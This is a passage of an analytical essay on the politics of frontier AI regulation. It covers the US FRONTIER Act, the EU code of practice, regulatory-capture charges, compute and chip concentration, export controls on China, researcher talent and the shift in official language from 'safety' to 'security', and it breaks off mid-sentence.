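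The election will still change which party controls the House, and the majority party's committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce it again, and Obernolte will then be in the minority. If the new version preempts less state law, the reason may be the change in committee control or the preferences of the voters who elected the new members. Any bill also needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

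### The EU's code of practice

The European Union published successive drafts of its rules, so outsiders could see more of the process. The code of practice describes one way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission between September 2024 and July 2025, with nearly 1,000 participants, including people from companies, universities and civil society. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung, first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance.

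Developers took part in the same plenary as everyone else and also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission said developers got these workshops because they would have to follow the code. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the largest companies privileged access, while civil society had little chance to speak in the larger meetings.

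Some changes went the way the companies wanted. Large-scale illegal discrimination had been on the list of risks that every developer of the most capable models must assess, but the third draft, in March 2025, made assessing it optional. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected. The final code requires all these developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further dangers. The final code also dropped a measure on checking the copyright status of data that developers obtain from others.

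The companies did not get everything they wanted. Large developers had opposed outside evaluation of the most capable models, but the final code still requires it, with exceptions. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, had called an earlier draft unworkable, and Meta refused to sign the final version. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that does not sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

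The workshops or the choice of experts could explain the discrimination change. Several of the people in charge had spent years on catastrophic risk and may have thought that discrimination belonged in other parts of EU law. The AI Act ties "systemic risk" to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which gave them a legal reason for the change. The US government opposed the code in a letter to the Commission in April 2025, too late to explain a change in the March draft. To show that the workshops mattered, a researcher would need their minutes or an example of a chair who changed their view after a workshop.

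### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of its regulation and uses it for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the usual outcome, because a few companies with a lot at stake organise better than millions of consumers who each lose a little. Companies can benefit by supporting rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

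Both left and right have made this charge against AI companies. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), on a conservative site, raises the question of who would benefit most from Amodei's proposed rules. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also wants regulation, and points out that Amodei called for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public.

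The critics describe two kinds of capture that need different evidence. Sacks alleges that rules are so heavy they protect the leading developers, while Hashim complains that the rules in the October draft would be too light to restrain them.

The usual reply to the first charge is that the bills mostly exempt small companies. Suppose outside assessment costs $30 million over three years. That is 0.6% of revenue for a developer that earns $5 billion in that time, but 60% for one that earns $50 million. A rule that applied to both would help the larger one a great deal. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the larger one could need a licensed assessor, so the bill does little to keep start-ups out. It might still handicap a developer that has just crossed the threshold and is trying to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI.

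Anthropic's supporters can also point to its June framework, which proposed that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones so that developers could not shop for a lenient one. A company that only wanted weak oversight would have had little reason to suggest this. But the October draft that lawmakers received left those ideas out, which weakens this defense. The omission is the best evidence the critics have, though Cimino's explanation that the draft was incomplete may be true.

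A more general defence is that developers know things that legislators need to know. Most people who can judge whether a test for loss of control works either work for a developer or used to. This justifies asking companies for evidence, but not letting them choose the thresholds or giving them meetings that exclude their critics.

Capture is hard to prove from drafts, because a rule that helps a company may also be a good rule. Licensed auditors suit a developer that already works with outside evaluators, but many safety groups want them too. Comparing drafts also misses options the drafters rejected before writing anything. Obernolte and Trahan may have ruled out a general licensing scheme for models because they knew neither the industry nor the president would accept it. If so, no draft would show the industry's influence.

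Even when the reasons for a change in a rule's text are known, the change may not affect what developers do. Bullock reports that xAI met California's requirement for a safety framework with a short, general one. xAI decided how much to tell the state's legislators, even though they had controlled the drafting of the law.

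## How much leverage do compute and talent give?

Owning something scarce gives influence only if others change what they do to keep getting it. Analysts have measured ownership of AI's main inputs fairly well, but the evidence of influence is uneven. In a few cases, a law, a contract or one of the parties documents the influence by recording an exchange. More often, people infer influence because the timing fits or an official had reason to be careful.

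### How concentrated each layer is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

For cloud computing, Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13% of worldwide spending in the third quarter of 2025. The three contribute

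29² + 20² + 13² = 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410

Other suppliers together had about 38%. Ten equal firms splitting that share would add only 10 × 3.8² ≈ 144 to the index, because squaring gives small shares little weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, about seven for 1,410.

The cloud market has since become slightly more concentrated. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gives shares of 28%, 21% and 14% for the next quarter, and their squares add up to 1,421. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives the three companies a combined 67% in the second quarter of 2026, so the squares of their shares add up to at least 67² ÷ 3 ≈ 1,496.

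Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts other layers of the industry on the same scale, mostly with figures for 2025.

| Layer | Largest suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | TSMC (Taiwan), 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | One firm with 57%, two others with the rest | 4,174 |
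| Chip-design software | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, 63% | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | One firm with 19% | about 1,150 |

The table has no row for AI chips because Akimitsu gives only the largest supplier's share, about 86%. That share alone would contribute 86² = 7,396 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Nvidia's share lower, at just over 60%, probably because it counts all the computing power in use, including chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. For a company that wants to buy chips, Nvidia's share is close to the higher figure. A company willing to rent can use Google's chips instead, so Nvidia has less leverage over it.

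The figure for models is probably too low. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that have a contract with one developer.

Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises with distance from the AI companies that people argue about. But high concentration does not guarantee influence. ASML has no competitor, yet the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept it from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019.

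China itself produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need. Akimitsu explains that a supplier in this position gains more leverage by refusing to sell than by raising prices. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost (an invented figure), doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by only about 0.1%, but a factory with no gallium could not make the chip. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. In November 2025 it suspended the ban for a year as part of a trade truce in which the United States also suspended some of its export rules. This was an exchange between governments, and China's control of rare earths probably mattered more than gallium.

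### Do the United States and China control 90% of the compute?

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) states that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Its source is the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* states that 90% of this computing power is located in the United States and China, which is a weaker claim than control. CNAS relies on the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of linked AI chips) and China had 15%.

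According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the data behind such shares covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. A cluster's location also does not show who uses it, because customers in other countries can rent it.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* later used customs records to make a broader estimate. It reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The combined share of about 82% does not show a decline from 90%, because the two estimates use different methods.

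Counting compute by owner gives a different answer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies just over 5%. The United States and China would then hold at least 75% together, and more if other American owners such as CoreWeave were included. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate made up roughly a third of China's compute by the end of 2025.

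About 80% is therefore the better-supported figure for the share of AI compute located in the United States and China. The 90% figure might still be right for the compute that trains frontier models, but nobody seems to have measured that separately, and Epoch AI thinks most AI compute goes to other uses. The United States also has about seven times as much compute as China, so their combined share doesn't show how unequal they are.

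### What chip controls did to Chinese developers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. From November 2023, Chinese-owned companies also needed a licence to receive advanced chips in other countries. The Commerce Department reminded exporters of this rule in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig. But Chinese companies could still rent these chips. *The New York Times* reported that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia.

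The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips that go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to Chinese-owned companies, wherever the data centre is. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. American-owned companies in those five countries are mostly exempt, which gives them an advantage over local data-centre owners.

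The reported effects are substantial, but most have not happened yet. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. This forecast comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete cut-off, whereas the rule requires licences. The rule also affects third parties, and data centres in Asia are already approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones.

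Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date. One of the newspaper's sources partly blamed the delay on OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Here the companies slowed a competitor through their own decisions, without a government order. Their influence was limited, because Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models instead, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

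Observers disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. American officials accused Moonshot of using it to build its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the charge and pointed to the model's technical innovations.

Kimi K3 was close to the American models in some respects and well behind in others. British and American government testers asked it to exploit 41 recent flaws in a widely used browser component. It never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. On a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts,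 while the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have found those models less useful for attacks.

Estimates of the overall gap start at a few months. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) thinks Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. By Akimitsu's count, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models of 2025 and American ones 68, and in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models accounted for about two-thirds of usage on OpenRouter.

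A country with about a tenth of the world's AI compute seems able to stay within a year of the leaders, at least for now. The controls may still have worked, because the gap might have closed without them, though nobody can observe that outcome. The report about Moonshot is some evidence that compute still limits the company's pace. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so Chinese chips cannot soon replace the compute that the controls block.

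None of this strongly supports the view that owners decide. The US government imposed the controls on sales to China even though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed them.

### Allies that depend on American models

The White House's June 2026 export control order on Anthropic's models also affected allied countries. Bracy collected reactions in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, warned that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". The British MP Al Carns complained that researchers, companies and hospitals in Britain had lost a model they were trying out. Woodward and Rogoyski report that President Emmanuel Macron said European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

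These were warnings, not changes of policy. The European Commission had proposed its technological sovereignty package before the order, and Canada published an AI strategy with similar aims the same week, so the order can't have prompted either. CNAS (2026) counted 16 governments backing "sovereign AI" projects in 2023 and 67 countries plus the EU by mid-2026. Governments were trying to reduce their dependence well before June, though the order may have strengthened the case for doing so.

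Most of these projects replace one dependence with another. According to CNAS, Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects, and about half of all projects involve an American company. Of 25 national models whose developers disclose what they built on, 14 use Meta's Llama. Because Llama is open-weight, Meta cannot switch these models off, but running more of them still takes American chips.

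The United Arab Emirates is the best documented case in which dependence on American compute changed a government's policy. In an agreement with the US government, it accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips for a planned five-gigawatt AI campus.

Woodward and Rogoyski think such leverage weakens with use, and compare it with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS service in a crisis, and Russia, China and even Europe, an ally, each paid for their own systems. The comparison is helpful but imperfect. A navigation satellite lasts for years, while a frontier model becomes outdated in months, so a country would have to keep paying for its own frontier models.

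American developers also depend on foreign customers for a growing part of their revenue. If Washington often cut off allies, it would push those customers towards Chinese or European models. This risk probably restrains Washington to some extent, but it did not stop the June order.

### Did investment soften the rules?

If Lindblom is right that governments avoid upsetting investors, we would expect lenient rules wherever AI investment supports the economy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, roughly 2% of US economic output.

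The companies' spending makes up a larger share of growth than of output, because growth depends on how much spending *increases*. Suppose they had spent $400 billion the year before, in an economy of $33 trillion.

Contribution to growth = (670 − 400) ÷ 33,000 ≈ 0.8 percentage points

If imported equipment accounts for half of the extra spending, the contribution to growth drops to about 0.4 points, since imports do not count as American output. If the companies spend $670 billion again the next year, the contribution is zero. A politician who worries about growth therefore has reason to care whether companies keep raising their spending, not just maintain it.

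The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of US output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Without AI, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more, so Furman did not conclude that the economy would have stood still. In November 2026, Axios reported that AI investment had also helped push growth in the third quarter to an annual rate of 4.3%.

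So politicians had a motive for leniency, but it is harder to show that they acted on it. Some states' tax laws explicitly trade concessions for investment and jobs. Virginia, for example, generally exempts data-centre equipment from sales tax if the owner invests at least $150 million and creates 50 jobs. These concessions are well documented, but they concern taxes, not how developers build or test models.

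The US government's treatment of Nvidia is a closer case. On December 8, 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. He said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) describes the rule that followed in January, under which officials consider each licence application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The rule, published in the Federal Register, also added conditions, including an independent laboratory's check of every shipment. The owner of a scarce product got a softer rule, and the president justified it on economic grounds. But the rule concerned chip sales, and ten months later the same administration restricted the rental of such chips to Chinese companies.

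The evidence that fear of losing investment shapes policy is weakest for rules on frontier models themselves. When Trump postponed his order on AI and cybersecurity in May 2026, he cited competition with China, not investment. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, partly to reduce the burden on business, but it left most duties of frontier developers alone. Fear of losing investment may have influenced both decisions, but neither record proves it.

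Owners also disagree about what they want, so no government decision will please every large investor. In July 2026, after reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement supporting open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite an Axios report that both were arguing the opposite in Washington.

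### Data centres on the ballot

Local voters have been much less worried than national politicians about deterring investors. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in 10 states, by a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and sided against data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' complaints.

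These places are not a random sample, because measures reach the ballot mostly where opponents have already organised. But opposition had also been growing more widely. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a US survey in which opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points in four months.

The votes are good evidence against the claim that communities are afraid to refuse AI investment. Resistance is strongest locally, probably because neighbours bear much of the noise and pollution while the benefits to growth and national security go to the whole country. A data centre also creates few permanent jobs for its size, so a town loses less by refusing one than by refusing a car factory.

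A refusal does the company little harm if another county is nearly as suitable. The harm grows as more places refuse, especially if electricity is in short supply. Akimitsu notes that a typical new power plant waits about five years to connect to the American grid. Sites that already have power are therefore scarce, which gives leverage to the local governments that approve them.

There is also evidence of investors getting what they want. Marciniak reports that electricity supply plans in Georgia have linked the growth of data centres to keeping coal and gas plants available. In London, data centres compete with housing for grid connections, and limited capacity has delayed some new homes. These effects on other people are documented, but it is an inference that officials favoured the data centres because they feared losing them.

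The local votes, like Ireland's and Ohio's electricity rules, leave companies free to decide what to train. The votes would influence frontier AI only if they made compute noticeably scarcer, or if politicians in Washington began to fear voters more than investors.

### Where researchers work and what they earn

Talent is harder to count than chips because researchers differ enormously and can move. The think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker* covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth of these researchers in 2022, 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. But 47% had earned their first degree in China and only 18% in the United States, so the American lead depended on immigration. A more recent chart from *The Economist*, reproduced in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), still shows the two countries well ahead of the rest.

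Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford's finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in 2025 alone. These figures imply that for every 100 arrivals in 2017, there were about 55 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. A fall in arrivals does not mean that American companies are losing the researchers they already have.

Governments have some control over these movements, including through visas, which companies bidding for researchers cannot issue. A US rule introduced in September 2025 charges employers $100,000 for some new skilled-worker visas, which may explain part of the fall. Earlier that year, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

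Within countries, researchers have moved from universities to companies. According to Stanford's *AI Index* for 2024, about 41% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2011 and about 42% into universities. By 2022 the shares were 71% and 20%. Marciniak writes that university groups without much compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier models, so governments that want independent advice have fewer people to ask. Governments may have made more lenient decisions because of this, but that is only an inference.

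The pay of top AI researchers shows how scarce they are. *The New York Times* reported in August 2025 that Meta had agreed to pay Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model. But high pay is evidence only that researchers can bargain over money, not over what the company does, and someone with $250 million at stake has good reason not to try to change what it does.

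### What employees can make a company do

Employees have sometimes changed a company's policy. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The timing and Google's own statements make this a fairly well documented case of staff influence. But Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025.

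The OpenAI employees who helped bring Sam Altman back as chief executive in 2023 had more leverage, but they did not use it to restrain the company.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. They did not address their employers or threaten to leave or stop work. By itself the letter is closer to persuasion, which Barnett and Duvall do not count as power, though legislators may take warnings more seriously from people who build the systems.

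Two months later Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call. The timing suggests that the letter had some effect on them, although Amodei had been asking for stricter regulation since at least June, and new models were giving company leaders other reasons for concern. Internal messages in which executives discussed the letter, or worried about resignations, would be stronger evidence of its effect.

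Employees' leverage also depends on who objects. If the people who run a company's largest training runs left together, its next model would probably be late. A company can lose a few safety researchers without delaying anything, and in October OpenAI dismissed three. A threat by 1,100 people spread across several companies would also be hard to organise, because each company would gain if only its rivals' staff stopped work.

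Researchers have leverage because companies cannot easily replace them. AI systems that do more of the research would make replacing them easier, so the development that the signatories want to slow could weaken their own position.

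## Do the words safety, security and innovation change policy?

Between 2023 and 2026, governments used the word "safety" less and less in discussing AI. Britain and the United States dropped it from the names of their testing institutes, and in New Delhi dozens of governments endorsed a declaration on AI that does not contain it. If how governments define a problem determines their policy, these changes in wording should have changed what they did about developers. But a new president or an alarming new model can change both the words and the policy, so the effect of the words is hard to isolate.

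### Three explanations and their timing

The framing may shape the policy, as when officials come to think of AI as a security matter and so turn to intelligence agencies and export controls. Or officials may already want something, such as growth or a good relationship with Washington, and choose words that suit it. An event, such as a serious cyberattack, may also change the words and the policy together.

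| Explanation | What changes first | What else should be true |
|---|---|---|
| **The frame drives policy** | The wording, while officials' interests and the technology stay much the same | Governments that do not adopt the wording do not adopt the policy |
| **Interests drive the frame** | The government, its budget or its alliances | Policy barely moves when only the wording changes |
| **An event drives both** | The event, with wording and policy following close together | Officials who used different frames before the event move the same way after it |

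A speech can come before a policy without causing it, because politicians often prepare the public for decisions they have already made. Suppose a minister decides in March to restrict a model, gives a speech about security in April and signs the order in May. A researcher would need internal papers from March to see that the decision came before the speech, because the public record would show only the speech and the order.

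The explanations can also apply to different parts of one policy. An event may explain why a government acts, while the frame may explain which agency it puts in charge.

### "Risk" and "safety" in the summit declarations

The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, correctly reported that the New Delhi declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety". The table shows how often each word appears in the body of the four summit texts, including variants such as "risks" and "risk-based".

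| Summit text | Risk | Safety | Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The Paris figures come from the version of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) that the Council of the European Union circulated three days before the summit. The New Delhi figures come from the Embassy of India in Belgrade's copy of the final *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

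The raw counts exaggerate the early part of the decline because the Seoul text is shorter. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) has about 1,100 words, while its *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) has about 640. Per 1,000 words, uses of "risk" fell from about 16 to about 6, but uses of "safety" rose slightly, from about 11 to about 12. Half of the uses of "safety" in the Seoul text are in the names of existing or newly launched initiatives, such as the safety institutes and the companies' safety commitments. The leaders' text is also only part of what governments agreed at Seoul, since the summit produced a separate ministers' statement with many more signatories, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*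 (2024).

CEPA interprets the four summits as a gradual shift from safety to growth. The declining use of the word "safety" fits that interpretation, but "innovation" went only from two uses to four. The New Delhi text is mostly about access to AI resources, skills and the spread of useful applications, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

Signing a declaration is weak evidence of what a government believes. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley declaration, and all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on the embassy's list for New Delhi. So 27 of the 29 signed a text that mentions risk 18 times and, a little over two years later, one that never mentions it. It is more likely that they accepted a draft that suited the host than that nearly all of them had stopped worrying about risk. The revised draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026)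 already contained neither word nine days before the New Delhi declaration was adopted, so late bargaining did not remove them. This supports the venue view better than the view that frames decide.

Omitting the words did not restrain the signatories afterwards either. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026 and ordered Anthropic to withhold two models from foreigners in June. Most European governments also endorsed it, yet in September many European leaders called for mandatory testing before release.

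Interests explain the change of tone at the Paris summit fairly well. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) attributes the change to new leaders in Washington and Brussels and to competition for economic growth. At the summit, President Macron said that Europe had to "resynchronize" with the rest of the world. Trump had already revoked his predecessor's AI order in January, so American policy changed before Vice President Vance's speech about opportunity.

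### What changed when the institutes changed their names

On February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes him as saying that the institute's work "won't change".

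Some policy did change. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. According to the press release, it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its stated scope, since it had listed societal impacts among the subjects of its evaluations in 2024. It is less clear how much work on bias it had been doing. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence.

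The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected work on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. These explanations suggest that the new name described work the institute was already doing. They came from the people responsible for the change, who had reasons to play it down, but the institute also continued to cover a subject that its new name does not suggest. A written statement to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from their misuse, and called the institute critical to dealing with this.

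Budgets are a better test of policy than a minister's assurances. The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million in each later year until 2029/30, a cut of 9% before inflation. Both figures are from after the renaming, so they cannot show whether the new name affected the budget, but they do show that the budget is not planned to grow under the name "security".

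The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on June 3, 2025, that the US AI Safety Institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing (NIST, 2025).

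Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. MacKenzie's organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted the institute to survive, so it had some reason to be encouraging.

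CAISI was still testing models before release in 2026, which supports MacKenzie's argument. Security work had also begun under the old name. In November 2024, under Joe Biden, the institute set up a taskforce with the defence and energy departments, among others, to test models for national security risks. "Demonstrable" is the word most likely to have had an effect, because it gives staff a reason to put off work on hazards that no model has yet shown, such as loss of human control. Comparing CAISI's tests, staff and budget before and after June 2025 would show whether the word had that effect.

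*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) attributes the renamings and the summits' changing titles to independent causes, but describes them all as moves away from checking for catastrophic risk before release. It also reports that Britain's institute and several private evaluators have expanded their pre-release testing of developers' models. This testing grew while "safety" was disappearing from official titles, which suggests that it didn't depend on the word.

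### What senators and executives said

Leach looked more closely at how ideas pass from companies to politicians, studying six Senate AI hearings from 2023 and 2024 with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of their testimony into themes. Three themes recurred among industry witnesses and senators: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve the country's values.

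The best evidence that an idea passed from one group to the other is a claim that was repeated without its caveat. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning this limit.

The method makes such examples easy to find. Leach looked for beliefs about progress and for industry-dominated descriptions of the public interest, and illustrates each theme without counting how often senators challenged it or testing what happened to policy. Blumenthal's record counts against Leach's argument that a belief in inevitability keeps senators from considering strong laws. He shared much of the industry's language, but in September 2023, about six weeks after comparing AI to a gold rush, he joined Senator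 Josh Hawley in proposing one of the strictest rules on offer, a licensing regime run by an independent body for companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. Congress did not adopt it.

The executives' own language is the subject of *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, which analyses 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two each by seven executives and investors. They include Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Google's Sundar Pichai and Marc Andreessen. The study labels sentences that express or reject an excessive trust in technology, and records how the writer responds to worries about AI. Each label has a weight of 1 or 2, and the score adjusts for length:

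Adherence = (weighted pro-technology labels per 1,000 words) − (weighted opposing labels per 1,000 words)

Suppose a 2,000-word essay has six sentences with a pro-technology label of weight 2 and four with one of weight 1. Per 1,000 words, that gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. If opposing sentences are worth 5 points per 1,000 words, adherence is 8 − 5 = 3.

Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Ten of the 14 texts promised a near-utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable source of progress. In 13 of the 14, the author admitted a risk and then defended technology or proposed more of it. The other text was Andreessen's manifesto, in which he admitted no risks.

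Two texts per person are too few to show that anyone changed their mind. Amodei's first text is remarks on a safety policy and his second is an essay on AI's possible benefits, so a higher score for the second is unsurprising. The study acknowledges that occasion and audience affect the scores. Its scoring also counts a technical remedy as a pro-technology response, so an executive who answers a worry about hacking by proposing stronger safeguards gains points. This is a questionable measure of *excessive* trust in technology, since safeguards may be the right answer to hacking.

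The study attributes the change mostly to technical breakthroughs, commercial competition and rivalry with China, which fit the second and third explanations in the table better than the first. It deliberately leaves out the effects on readers, so it is evidence that executives' language responds to circumstances, but it is not evidence that governments respond to executives' language.

### Experiments that change only the wording

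Survey experiments avoid the timing problem by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same subject. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three such experiments in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total. Different groups read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

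This is direct evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from present harms. It is weaker evidence about governments, because an agency with a hundred staff has to choose what to test, whereas a citizen can worry about one harm without neglecting the other.

Experiments on officials are harder because there are few officials to ask. Suppose 62% of people support mandatory testing when a question mentions "security" and 58% when it mentions "safety" (invented figures). The margin of error for the four-point difference is roughly twice its standard error:

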